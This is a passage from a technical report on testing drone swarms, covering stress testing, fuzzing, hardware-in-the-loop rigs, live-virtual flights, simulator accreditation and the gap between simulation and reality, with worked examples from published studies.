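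Many searches can also reach failures that hardly matter. A simulated gust can always be strong enough to push two drones together. Adaptive stress testing deals with this by looking for the most likely route to a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop. At each time step, a program called the solver picks the disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors. The simulator advances one step, then reports how likely those disturbances were and whether the failure has happened. Over many runs, the solver learns by trial and error which choices earn a high score. In simplified form, the score for a run is

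$$S = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t) - d$$

where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*. The last term, *d*, is the distance by which the run missed a failure, or zero if it failed. As *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains, this term guides the search while it is still finding only successful runs.

Suppose two drones collide either after a gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or after three lost messages in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The three losses together have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The losses score −6.9 and the gust scores −9.2, so the search converges on the lost messages, which are also the more useful finding for an engineer.

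In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns airliners of impending collisions. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near-collisions and reported them to the development team. Their solver needs no access to the system's internals. It can work by choosing the starting values of the simulator's random number generator, which makes the method practical for large programs.

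They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only the new one fails. A team that often changes its swarm's software could use this to check each update for new failures.

A search can also look for the boundary between passing and failing. If a swarm gets through a gap of 6 meters but deadlocks at 5.5, engineers can compare two nearly identical runs and find where they diverge. The worst run may involve so many problems at once that the cause of the failure is hard to isolate.

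### Fuzz testing swarm algorithms

Fuzz testing finds software bugs by running a program on many altered inputs and watching for failures. Ordinary fuzzers favor inputs that run code no earlier input has reached. Jung, Ahad and colleagues explain in *SWARMFLAWFINDER* that this works poorly for swarms because drones run the same loop of code over and over. A few tests therefore cover most of the code but only a few of the ways the group can behave.

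Their tool, SwarmFlawFinder, instead estimates how much an outside drone affects each member of the swarm. It adds the drone to a simulation and compares the run with altered versions of the same run. When a test produces a new pattern of influence, the tool runs similar tests. Otherwise it makes a larger change.

The team ran the tool for 24 hours on each of four published algorithms for navigation, search and rescue, with swarms of 4 to 15 drones. A run counted as a failure if a drone crashed or the mission took more than twice its usual time. The tool found 42 distinct flaws, all of which the algorithms' developers confirmed. The four algorithms were not a random sample of the 46 the team had found with available code, because 20 would not run and most of the others had no real cooperation between drones or no way to add an outside object.

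One of the flaws matters especially for expendable swarms. In a search algorithm where drones bid for tasks, the program did not exclude crashed drones from the bidding. When it assigned a task to a crashed drone, the swarm waited indefinitely for that drone to finish. The first crash could therefore make the whole mission fail, even if the user had accepted the loss of a few drones.

The team's fixes to the navigation algorithm worked individually, but two of them conflicted when combined. One made the drones wait for stragglers and the other made them react more strongly to obstacles, so the swarm often got stuck near an obstacle. The team weakened some of the changes, and another 24 hours of searching found no more flaws.

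Other failures come from badly chosen settings, such as the distance at which a drone starts to react to an obstacle. Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2021) built Swarmbug, a tool that traces these failures to particular settings and suggests better values. It produced seven valid fixes in four algorithms. Swarmbug tries each new value in 100 simulated missions, then tests the promising ones for hours under more varied conditions. In one algorithm, a new value passed all 100 initial missions but failed 614 of the 6,311 missions in the longer test.

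### Learned opponents and language models

Some recent work replaces the search program with an opponent that learns. *UC-PSRO* (2026), motivated by a US Air Force request for software to coordinate 200 drones, trains a simulated swarm and its adversary against each other. Each side learns to respond to the range of strategies the other has developed so far. The method is intended to train the swarm, but testers could use the same opponents against a different swarm.

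A swarm trained with unreliable communication completed its mission more often as communication in the tests became more limited. The paper calls this counterintuitive. The swarm may have learned to do without messages, or the simulation may reward silence in a way that real missions would not. A tester would need to find out which before relying on the result.

Automated test generation is more developed for single drones than for swarms. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) cites competitions between test-generation tools in 2024, 2025 and 2026. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) searches for cases in which false satellite data disrupts a single drone's learned navigation, and leaves groups of drones to future work.

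Language models can do much of the work of setting up tests. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents divide the work of writing a scenario, preparing the simulator, planning the drone's mission and analyzing the results. The system focuses on individual drones rather than swarms.

In *SkySim* (2026), a language model translates plain-English orders into movements for a simulated swarm, but people chose the stress tests. One test ordered ten drones to converge on a single point, and another ordered each drone to swap places with the one opposite. The drones completed the swap safely. In the convergence test, some briefly came slightly closer than 0.8 meters, the distance at which the controller starts pushing them apart. This counts as a failure if 0.8 meters is a safety limit, but not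 if it is only the trigger for the controller to act.

A language model could write hundreds of such orders with little effort, and a search program could score the results. But the model may tend to propose hazards that people have already described, so the search program would still have to look for unfamiliar ones.

### What a search can show

When a search finds no failures, a different search may still find some. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) looked for cases in which one drone's false position leads to a collision or stalls another drone in the swarm. Their first tool had an average success rate of 48.8% on one well-known flocking algorithm and found no failures in a second, designed by Olfati-Saber. Their next tool found failures in both, with average success rates of 60.2% and 86.5%.

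The second algorithm was already vulnerable when the first tool tested it. The tool's method for estimating which drones influenced one another did not suit that swarm's network, and its search could overshoot the conditions that caused a failure. A team that used only the first tool might have concluded that the algorithm was safe.

A failure that the search does find is stronger evidence, provided the simulator is credible under those conditions. The search moves toward extreme conditions, where engineers are least likely to have compared the simulator with real flight, and the failures it finds there can come from a mistake in the simulator as easily as from a flaw in the swarm.

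Engineers can judge a finding by checking which parts of the simulator it depends on. The swarm that waited for a crashed drone would wait in any weather, because the flaw was in how it assigned tasks. A collision in which two simulated drones overlap by only a few centimeters depends on how the simulator models airflow, delays and position errors. The team would need to reproduce that collision in a more detailed simulator or in flight before redesigning the swarm to prevent it.

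Simulators can also miss failures. To compare Swarmbug with manual tuning, Jung and colleagues raised one algorithm's obstacle-sensing distance from 0.3 to 0.4 by hand. The new value passed 200 simulated runs without a crash, but when they flew it on six small drones in a laboratory, two of the drones collided. With Swarmbug's value of 0.6, the drones flew safely. That single flight is weak evidence that 0.6 is reliable, but the collision shows that 0.4 was not safe despite passing all 200 simulated runs.

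### Why search results are not failure rates

A search deliberately runs more tests in bad conditions, so the share of its runs that fail is a poor estimate of how often the swarm would fail in use. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) measured the difference in benchmark games played by small groups of AI agents. Each agent had learned to estimate how well the group would do from a given position. The paper's method, DisQ, skips starting positions where these estimates roughly agree and runs tests from those where they differ widely.

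A game counted as a failure if its score fell within about the lowest 5% of scores from random starts. In one game, random testing therefore produced 1,250 failures in 25,000 runs, or 5%. A genetic search combined with DisQ produced 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, or 23%, with the same agents and only the choice of starting positions changed. Selecting starting positions can also make a system look better than it is. In a different game with three agents, the positions that DisQ selected from a random set led to higher scores than random testing did.

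Testers can recover a rate by giving each run a weight, a technique called importance sampling:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *N* is the number of runs, and *F*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 if it did not. The weight is *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability of that run's conditions in actual use and *q* is the probability that the test program would choose them.

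Suppose strong wind occurs on 2% of missions, but a test program uses it in 80% of runs. The swarm fails in 30% of the windy runs and 0.1% of the calm ones, so about 24% of all test runs fail. Weighting each windy run by 0.02/0.8, or 0.025, and each calm run by 0.98/0.2, or 4.9, gives an estimated failure rate across missions of about 0.7%.

A single failure can change the corrected estimate substantially. In this example, one failure in calm air counts as much as 196 in strong wind. A campaign of 1,000 runs would include only 200 calm ones, usually with no failures among them, giving an estimate of about 0.6%. One calm failure would raise it to about 1.1%. The method also requires that the program have some chance of selecting every condition that can cause a failure, and that testers know that chance. Adaptive stress testing does not directly meet these requirements, because it keeps changing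 its choices as it learns and looks for one likely path to failure when there may be many others.

The probability that a swarm will meet a given condition in actual use is often hard to estimate. Weather records can supply it for wind, but there may be no comparable record of how an opponent will behave. An opponent who discovers that a swarm fails under certain conditions will also try to create them, so a failure rate based on how often those conditions arise by chance could be far too low. For such conditions, knowing which failures an opponent could cause may be more useful than estimating an overall failure rate.

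## Hardware-in-the-loop rigs and mixed real and simulated swarms

A simulation relies on assumptions about how quickly the onboard computers react and how many radio messages get lost. Before flying a whole swarm, testers can replace these assumptions with real equipment, either on a hardware-in-the-loop rig or in a live-virtual test with a few real drones.

### The parts of a rig

*aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rig for two drones. A desktop workstation simulates the aircraft, their surroundings and the readings from their cameras and laser scanners. It sends these readings to two small computers of the kind the drones carry, each running one drone's software. The computers send flight commands back to the workstation, which moves the simulated aircraft.

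The rig has two networks. The first is wired and carries the simulated sensor readings, standing in for the cables inside each drone. The second carries messages between the drones. Engineers can run the second network over cable first and then switch to the radios intended for the mission. A fault that appears only after the switch probably involves the radio link.

Some rigs also include the flight controller, the circuit board that stabilizes the aircraft. In *RflyUT-Sim* (2025), a platform for testing low-altitude drone traffic, a real flight controller exchanges sensor data and control signals with the simulator over a USB cable. Panerati and colleagues consider including the real board less important than it used to be, because a simulator can now run the same firmware with synchronized clocks. They expect more trouble from the onboard computer that handles vision and coordination,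 since its processor, memory and cooling differ greatly from those of a developer's workstation. For cheap drones, including a few flight controllers still seems worthwhile, because boards from different batches may behave differently.

Radios on a bench are so close together that almost every message gets through. A channel emulator makes the link more realistic by weakening, delaying or distorting the signal between radios. Engineers can then reproduce the same bad link after each software change.

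McManus, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs*, used an emulator to debug their software before flying up to nine drones. The software tried different receiver gains, which set how strongly a radio amplifies incoming signals, to learn which one delivered the most data. It settled on a best gain in one flight trial but not in another less than 15 minutes earlier. Data rates also varied widely between radios 30 meters apart, even though the drones were hovering. An emulator programmed with a constant loss rate would not have reproduced these changes. McManus and colleagues seem right to have used theirs only for debugging and based their results on the flights.

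The rig also needs a common clock. If the flight simulator advanced by one second while the network simulator advanced by half a second, drones would be in the wrong places when messages reached them. *FlyNetSim* (2018) synchronized the two kinds of simulator and could also connect real drones to a simulated network. Panerati and colleagues ran software-only simulations in which every program took its time from the simulator. Otherwise, a program may reject sensor readings as out of date, and the aircraft can become unstable.

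Those simulations ran faster than real time, but a rig with real radios can't. Even if each mission lasted ten minutes, repeating the Army's 10,000 simulated searches on a rig would take nearly ten weeks of continuous operation. Testers have to choose which runs to repeat, and failures found by an automated search are good candidates.

### Faults that appear on real hardware

*UB-ANC Drone* (2015) states that if the core software works in its emulator, it will also work on the drone. Panerati and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that much of the gap between simulation and reality arises where separate pieces of software and hardware meet. They list faults that their rig should expose, including overheating, delays and lost messages, but they report simulation speeds rather than faults found on the rig. It therefore remains unclear how often such a rig catches problems that simulation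 missed.

Processor overload is one likely fault, and it can depend on swarm size. Suppose each drone broadcasts ten messages a second and an onboard computer can process 450. In a swarm of five, the computer receives 40 a second from the drone's neighbors. In a swarm of 50, it receives 490, so the queue grows by 40 every second. If the software processes messages in order, the information it uses gets almost a tenth of a second older every second. Within four seconds, the delay would exceed the 0.31-second limit calculated earlier for 50 drones that all respond to one another. Once someone notices the problem, they can keep the queue from growing by having the software discard old messages.

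Testers can find this fault with fewer than 50 onboard computers. *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2025) describes a rig of four simulated aircraft, each with the same onboard computer as the real drones, linked by cable or mesh radio. An ordinary computer could add the messages of 46 more drones to a similar rig, which would reveal the overload but not whether 50 radios could share the channel.

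Heat can cause the same kind of delay later in a mission, because a processor slows down when it gets hot. A five-minute bench test may end before this happens. Cooling on the bench also differs from cooling inside an airframe, so the computer should sit in its real housing during the test.

Clock drift is easier to miss. If one drone's clock gains 20 microseconds every second and another's loses as much, the clocks differ by 0.14 seconds after an hour. A drone that uses timestamps to judge the age of a message would then misplace a neighbor flying at 5 meters per second by 0.7 meters. Satellite navigation normally corrects the clocks, so the error would build up only when the signal is missing. A rig that supplies the same time to every computer hides this fault, so testers need some runs in which the drones rely on their own clocks.

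Firmware differences can also disrupt a swarm even when every drone passes its individual tests. One version might report altitude above sea level and the next above the takeoff point. Panerati and colleagues reduce the risk of mismatched versions by building the simulated and onboard software from the same set of instructions. But drones bought or repaired at different times may still carry different firmware, so a rig should include both the oldest and newest versions in the swarm.

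### One algorithm from simulation to flight

In *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, Combs tested one swarm algorithm with modeling, then software-in-the-loop tests, and then flights, without using a hardware rig between the last two stages. The flights produced 13 data sets from three-drone swarms over two days.

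The distances between drones differed from the ideal by 5.61 meters on average, and the drones violated the separation limits less than 6.39% of the time. In the best cases, the average difference was 0.27 meters and violations took up 0.43% of the time. The overall average error was about 20 times the best one, so a single good flight could have made the algorithm look much more accurate than it was.

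The drones exchanged updates five times a second and lost an average of 4.94% of them. At best, messages arrived less than 0.04 seconds late. That delay is much shorter than the 0.2 seconds between updates, so a single lost message would have mattered more.

The average loss rate doesn't show whether the losses came one at a time or in bursts. If each message had an independent 4.94% chance of being lost, a given link would lose five in a row only about once in eight days of continuous flight. Yet the drones that Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew had outages lasting whole seconds. A simulator that reproduced the average loss but treated each loss as independent would almost never produce such an outage. Testers should therefore record the length of every communication gap and use those gaps in later simulations.

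Combs used the flights to find improvements to the algorithm and the test method. The results cover three drones, which form only three pairs. A swarm of 50 has 1,225 pairs, and its radios have to send many more messages over a shared channel.

### Flying real drones with simulated ones

Live-virtual testing can approach the scale of a 50-drone swarm with fewer real aircraft. A tracking system measures each real drone's position and sends it to a simulator, which treats the drone as a member of the simulated group. The real drone and its simulated neighbors then respond to each other.

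Edwards, deZonia and colleagues (2020), in *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments*, flew one real quadcopter with 49 simulated ones in a room 15 meters long. Each drone adjusted its speed toward a set value, steered toward where the others had been a moment earlier and kept its distance from close neighbors. Theory predicted that the delay and the strength of the attraction would determine whether the swarm flew in one direction, formed a ring around a fixed center or circled as a clump.

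The experiments produced all three patterns. In one, the researchers added 0.3 seconds of delay every ten seconds to push the swarm from one pattern to the next. They also found that different rotating patterns could occur under the same conditions, which the usual theory had not predicted. One successful test at a given delay therefore isn't enough, because the same swarm may behave differently if it starts from another arrangement.

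Edwards and colleagues argue that mixed experiments can capture radio effects that are hard to simulate. In this experiment, however, the simulator created the delay by storing old positions and calculated the distances between drones from perfect information. The real quadcopter mainly added the physics of flight, and it counted for only 2% of the swarm's average position, so even a large error in its flight would barely have changed the pattern. In *Collective motion patterns of swarms with delay coupling* (2016), four real robots and 46 virtual ones formed a ring together under an added delay of 2.5 seconds. Testers could repeat such an experiment with more real drones each time and check whether the pattern changes.

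Live-virtual tests are better suited to command software, which has to display 50 positions and send 50 sets of orders whether or not the aircraft are real. They also work well for task allocation. In *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Cheney and King (2020) simulated drones that searched for targets and shared the work of confirming them. In a run with three drones, the rule for dividing this work gave too much weight to how close a drone was to a target, so drones interrupted their searches to confirm targets they had just found, which the designers had not intended. Simulated drones were enough to reveal this fault because it was in the decision rule.

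An operator can also practice supervising a large group this way. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes virtual swarm members working alongside physical ones. Simulated drones fail to start or tip over on landing only if someone programs them to, so a test without such problems will probably underestimate the operator's workload.

These tests are weakest at reproducing physical interactions between drones. If five real drones fly with 45 simulated ones, only 10 of the 1,225 pairs contain two real drones. In the other pairs, neither drone can disturb the other's air or damage it in a collision. If each drone sends ten messages a second, the real ones transmit only 50 messages a second instead of the full swarm's 500. Ground radios could send the rest, but their signals would come from the wrong places. The simulator can also add gusts where a simulated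 drone passes overhead and count overlapping positions as collisions, but these models also need testing.

### The F-35 precedent

The US military has accepted simulated evidence for a major decision when it could not get that evidence in flight. Smith explains in *Joint Simulation Environment* (2018) that testers could not carry out a significant percentage of the F-35 stealth fighter's operational test points on open-air ranges. According to the *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, the Joint Simulation Environment let testers test the aircraft against dense threats that open-air tests could not reproduce.

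DOT&E reported that the F-35 test plan required 64 simulated missions against modern threats. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* gives 2017 as the original date for the simulator, but the last mission took place in September 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) attributes the delays to technical problems and the pandemic, and notes that manufacturers had already built more than 900 F-35s. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

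Testers had to accredit the simulator, which means formally accepting it for a stated purpose, before they could use the results. Accreditation depended on verification and validation, which DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* identifies as a continuing cause of delay. GTRI, Georgia Tech's applied research institute, developed tools to compare the simulator's output with flight-test data, both for individual systems on the aircraft and for the way it combines information from its sensors. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test center, then finalized the accreditation.

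The Pentagon needed this simulator for conditions that nobody could fly, so flight data could not validate it there. Accrediting it therefore meant judging that a model that matched reality in simpler missions would remain accurate in denser ones. The same problem would arise if a team validated a swarm simulator with ten drones and used it to predict the behavior of 50.

A simulator needs further work when the aircraft's software changes. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that engineers began integrating a model of the aircraft's next software version into the simulator in August 2024 and planned to have it accredited in early fiscal year 2027, more than two years later. The aircraft software went through at least 13 iterations instead of the planned three. During fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on it, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

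### Accrediting a simulator for a cheap swarm

To accredit a swarm simulator, a team would first have to define its use, such as predicting separation and splitting among 50 drones in winds of up to 10 meters per second. It would then decide how much error to accept in each measure. Next it would compare the simulator's predictions with flights of real swarms of several sizes, because checking a single drone's flight path would not be enough.

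A cheap swarm is unlikely to get the years of simulator work that the F-35 received. That work can be worth the cost for a $2 trillion program, but a small drone program has far less money. Its software may also change every few weeks, so accreditation at the F-35's pace would apply to software that the swarm had long since stopped using.

With cheap drones, validation flights cost less, and the team can run each new version of the flight software directly in the simulator while keeping its existing models of air, radio and sensors. This works only while the swarm stays within the conditions the team has validated. For example, if an update makes the drones fly 2 meters apart instead of 10, the air each one pushes down may start to affect its neighbors, and the team will need new flights to check the model.

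## Controlled flights and the gap between simulation and reality

Researchers need real flights to check their simulators, but they rarely fly whole swarms. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley surveyed 330 papers that proposed new methods for controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to groups of robots. The papers came from the last five years of four engineering conferences. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1%, or about three papers, included one that flew more than three drones.

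Most of the other researchers worked in simulation or in indoor laboratories, where motion-capture cameras can locate each robot precisely and a local Wi-Fi network carries the messages. Indoor tests therefore avoid two of the main difficulties of working outdoors, position errors and weak radios.

### Eight drones sent to one point

Phillips and colleagues wanted to know whether a collision-prevention method with a mathematical basis would still work outdoors on small, limited hardware. They built eight identical quadrotors, each with a satellite receiver, a low-power radio and a Raspberry Pi (a small, inexpensive computer).

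The method uses reachable sets. A drone's reachable set is all the positions and speeds it could have within a stated time, in this case four seconds. Every half second, each drone does the following:

1. It estimates its position and speed, with an allowance for satellite navigation errors.
2. It computes a box that should contain everywhere its current motion could take it in the next four seconds.
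3. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
4. It compares its own box with each one it receives. If two boxes overlap, it stops and hovers.

At 10 meters per second, the box is at least 40 meters long. The method deliberately makes it larger than the true reachable set, so a drone may brake for a collision that would not have happened. A longer calculation gives a tighter box. In one example, the boxes of two drones overlapped when the computer had 1 millisecond for the calculation, but not when it had 50.

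For the test, the drones flew at the same altitude while tracking a target on the ground, a mission that would not normally bring them into conflict. The ground station then ordered them all to fly to a single point. This imitated a faulty command from the swarm's controller and would have caused the whole group to collide. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions an average of 3.2 seconds in advance and avoided them all.

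Phillips and colleagues use the number 140 both for individual drone flights and for attempts to force a collision, so it is unclear which they mean. Only six flights involved all eight drones, and these account for 48 individual drone flights. Any confidence bound on the result depends on which unit is correct, because eight drones reacting to the same command are not eight independent trials of the swarm.

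The average warning time is also a poor guide to the worst case. A drone that flies at 10 meters per second and brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs two seconds and 10 meters to stop, so a warning of 3.2 seconds is enough but one second is too short. A tester would want to know the shortest warning in the series.

The result also depends on the drones' ability to stop in midair. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up, so it would need to turn or climb instead, and might then cross another neighbor's path. Stopping has drawbacks even for quadrotors. The drones hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear, so a false alarm could halt a mission, and a swarm out of contact with its operator would hover until its batteries ran low.

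### Lost and late messages

Before the flights, the team tested the same software in a simulator with a perfect radio network. In the air, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have.

In an eight-drone flight from the first phase of experiments, the messages that arrived took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average, and none took more than a second. Two of the eight drones had a much wider range of delays than the rest, although all eight had the same hardware, software and settings. The team did not investigate why. In the second phase, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds.

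The flight logs also showed that the onboard computers sometimes took about 15 milliseconds to compute a box, when they had only 5. The software started another round of refinement whenever any time remained, even though each round took about twice as long as the one before. The team fixed this by having the software predict whether the next round would finish in time.

Nothing comparable could fix the radio losses, so Phillips and colleagues proposed a design rule that tolerates them. If each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is

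$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$$

The drones should therefore have time to send five messages before a collision. If a drone sends one every *T*ᵥ seconds, the fifth leaves 4*T*ᵥ after the first and arrives after a further delay τ. All of this has to fit within the time *T* that the boxes look ahead:

$$4T_v + \tau \le T$$

(The formula printed in the paper adds the delay to *T* instead of subtracting it, which would allow too long an interval between messages.)

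With a look-ahead of four seconds and a delay of half a second, the rule requires the drones to send a message at least every 0.875 seconds. They send one every half second, well within that limit. With the worst delay of 2.8 seconds, however, only the first three messages would arrive in time, and the chance of receiving at least one would fall to about 94%. The rule also leaves no time for braking, and it treats message losses as independent, although a real outage can block several messages in a row.

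### Flocks outside the simulator

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and in reality. For the eight quadrotors, most of the gap came from the radio. In a flock, the gap can also change which group behavior appears.

In 2018, Vásárhyelyi and colleagues followed their ten-drone flights with a flock of 30. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* notes that they tuned the flocking rules with an evolutionary algorithm and that the drones relied on satellite positions and radio messages. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) reports that outdoor flocks of this kind remain very sensitive to delays and to how strongly each drone reacts to its neighbors.

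Verdoucq and colleagues measured this sensitivity by running the same flocking rules in simulation and on ten quadcopters outdoors. Each drone responded to only two neighbors. The team varied the alignment gain, which sets how strongly a drone turns to match its neighbors' headings. At low values the drones milled around in a loose group, and at high values they all flew in the same direction. In a narrow range between the two, the group kept shifting between order and disorder.

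In 100 simulated runs at each setting, this unstable range was between 0.05 and 0.075, and the flock was fully aligned from 0.1 upward. Outdoors, the unstable range was from 0.1 to 0.2. Someone who relied on the simulation and chose 0.1 would have expected an orderly flock, but the real one would have been at the edge of instability. Flying near the transition may be useful, because the team found that a flock there responds more strongly to an intruder, but a tester first needs to know where the transition is.

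The team thinks the shift came mostly from the simulator's simplified model of how a drone moves. Communication delays, transmission errors and gusts, which the simulator also left out, made the flight results noisier. There was much less flight data than simulated data, and the result at one setting, 0.175, didn't fit the trend. The shift seems clear, but the exact limits of the unstable range outdoors are uncertain.

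A smaller onboard computer can also widen the gap. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), four quadrotors flew through a gate outdoors while keeping a triangular formation with a desired spacing of 2 meters, but they performed measurably worse than in simulation. Their controller samples many possible movements and favors the better ones, and the onboard computers could not sample as many as the simulation had. A hardware rig with the same computers could have revealed this before the flight.

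### Rankings that disappear on real robots

Experiments by Birattari's group in Brussels show that simulators often overestimate some automatically designed swarm controllers by a larger proportion than others. This makes simulation less useful for choosing between designs than it would be if it overestimated them all by the same proportion.

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine ways of evolving neural networks to control 20 e-pucks, the small wheeled robots that Bjerknes and Winfield also used. These methods work like the genetic algorithms that search for failures, except that they keep the networks with the best simulated scores. Each design could use up to 200,000 simulation runs. The robots had five missions, such as gathering on one of two black patches or driving through a gate in the right direction.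 Ten designs for each combination of method and mission produced 450 controllers, which the team ran both in simulation and on the real robots.

In simulation, the evolved controllers generally did well, and all the methods clearly beat a random walk, in which robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn by a random amount. On the real robots, the controllers did only slightly better than the random walk. The differences seen in simulation between the methods also disappeared, and the most sophisticated methods did no better than EvoStick, a basic method that Francesca and colleagues had introduced years earlier.

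The random walk performed about equally well in simulation and reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate. Hasselmann and colleagues argue that the problem was overfitting. Over many thousands of runs, evolution favors networks that exploit details of the simulator, including inaccurate ones. For example, simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls, while real ones tended to get stuck. Real robots also differed slightly in their sensors and motors, so they could not reproduce the orderly circling seen in simulation. Both problems were worse where robots crowded together.

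The team also tested a method called Chocolate, which builds a controller from a small set of prewritten behaviors, such as moving toward neighbors or stopping. It can produce far fewer designs than a neural network, so its controllers are less likely to rely on the simulator's errors. Its performance fell much less on the real robots, where it outperformed all nine evolutionary methods.

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, measured these losses in a smaller experiment with two missions. Chocolate's controllers lost 29% of their simulated score on real robots, while EvoStick's lost 81%. If an EvoStick controller scored 100 in simulation and a Chocolate controller scored 80, average losses would reduce their scores to 19 and about 57, so the controller that did better in simulation would do worse on real robots. Ligot and Birattari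 call this a rank inversion.

The gap can also improve performance. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) reports that ground robots did better in reality than in simulation on a speed-control mission, apparently because of a protection layer in their hardware. But another controller in the paper, meant to spread the robots out, made them gather instead. A single correction factor for the whole simulator would have been wrong in both cases.

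### Testing in a second simulator

If a controller overfits one simulator, testing it in a different one may expose the problem. Ligot and Birattari call the second simulator a pseudo-reality, and it doesn't have to be more accurate than the first. In their work, it had different amounts of noise in the robots' sensors and motors, so a controller that depended on the original settings would do worse in it.

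They checked the idea on 1,021 controllers that earlier studies had tested on real e-pucks. The controllers came from 18 design methods and covered 45 missions. They compared each controller's score on the real robots with predictions from the original simulator and from a pseudo-reality.

The original simulator's median error was 100% of the real score, equivalent to predicting 40 for a controller that scores 20. The pseudo-reality's median error was about 50%. For evolved neural networks, the original simulator's median error was about five times the real score, while the pseudo-reality's was about equal to the real score. For controllers designed by people, both simulators were off by less than 30%.

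Ranking the controllers was harder. Across 43,520 pairs, the original simulator identified the better controller 47% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing, and the pseudo-reality did so 54% of the time. The pseudo-reality was right for 67% of pairs from different families of design methods, but only 46% of pairs from the same family. Chance may explain some of these errors, because most of the controllers had run only once on real robots and a lucky run could reverse a close ranking.

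Ligot and Birattari also designed with the pseudo-reality as the simulator, and the losses on real robots were about the same. Chocolate lost 25% instead of 29%, and EvoStick lost 86% instead of 81%. The pseudo-reality had been useful because it was kept out of the design process, not because it was a better simulator, and it lost that advantage once the process could optimize for it.

A second simulator therefore seems a worthwhile and inexpensive way to reject fragile controllers for a drone swarm. It can't reliably choose between two similar controllers, and *Towards applied swarm robotics*, a review of the field, concludes that a second simulator can't guarantee reliability in the real world. The results also suggest that a controller optimized by computer over many thousands of simulated runs needs more real testing than a few handwritten rules with the same simulated score.

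### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization uses a similar idea during training, changing the simulated physics from run to run so a controller can't succeed by relying on one exact set of values.

*AirDreamer* (2026), a system for drone navigation, varies the drone's mass and inertia, its maximum thrust relative to its weight, its drag, and how strongly its rotors can turn it left or right. It multiplies the normal value of most of these by a random factor. For example, with factors from 0.8 to 1.2, a drone that normally weighs 1 kilogram would weigh between 0.8 and 1.2 kilograms in training. A controller trained only at 1 kilogram can learn exactly how hard to brake before a wall, but one trained across the range has to leave a larger margin or learn to adjust to how the drone responds.

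Simulations can also vary the sensors. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added errors of about 2% to a simulated drone's position measurements and blurred its depth images by random amounts. They had found that blur most closely matched the errors of a real depth camera outdoors. Without retraining, the controller then flew a real drone more than ten times as heavy as the simulated one, covering 650 meters in outdoor trials with obstacles. Randomization was probably not the only reason for this success, since the training also penalized jerky commands and the commercial drone's own flight controller handled the motors.

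That example involved a single drone. For swarms, the experiments by Hasselmann and colleagues give reason for caution. All the design methods they tested already used simulated sensor noise and random starting positions, but the evolved networks still lost most of their advantage on real robots.

Randomization can prepare a controller only for the variations included in the simulation. For a swarm, these should include message losses, delays and the air that drones push onto their neighbors, as well as the properties of each aircraft. The simulation should also draw separate values for each drone. If every drone in a run is 10% heavier than normal, the controller never has to coordinate unequal drones, as it will in a real swarm with cheap motors and sensors.

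Testers also need to keep some variations out of training. If a team trains and tests a controller on message losses of 0% to 30%, the test shows little about how it would perform at the 40% loss that the eight quadrotors had.

### Learned controllers in flight

*Towards applied swarm robotics* found few convincing experiments in which real robots used swarm controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Two reports from 2026 add flight results, though for small groups.

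In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, Choi, Ko and colleagues trained a swarm that exchanges no messages. One leader knows the route. The followers don't know which drone is the leader, and they stay with the group by detecting reflective tape on their neighbors with a laser scanner. The team measured the delays and errors of the real equipment and built them into the simulator. The controller then flew five real drones without further training.

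The swarm flew once in each of five settings, two indoors and three outdoors, without a collision. The distance between the closest pair of drones averaged 1.3 to 1.6 meters, depending on the setting, and no pair came within 0.4 meters, the threshold for a collision in the simulator.

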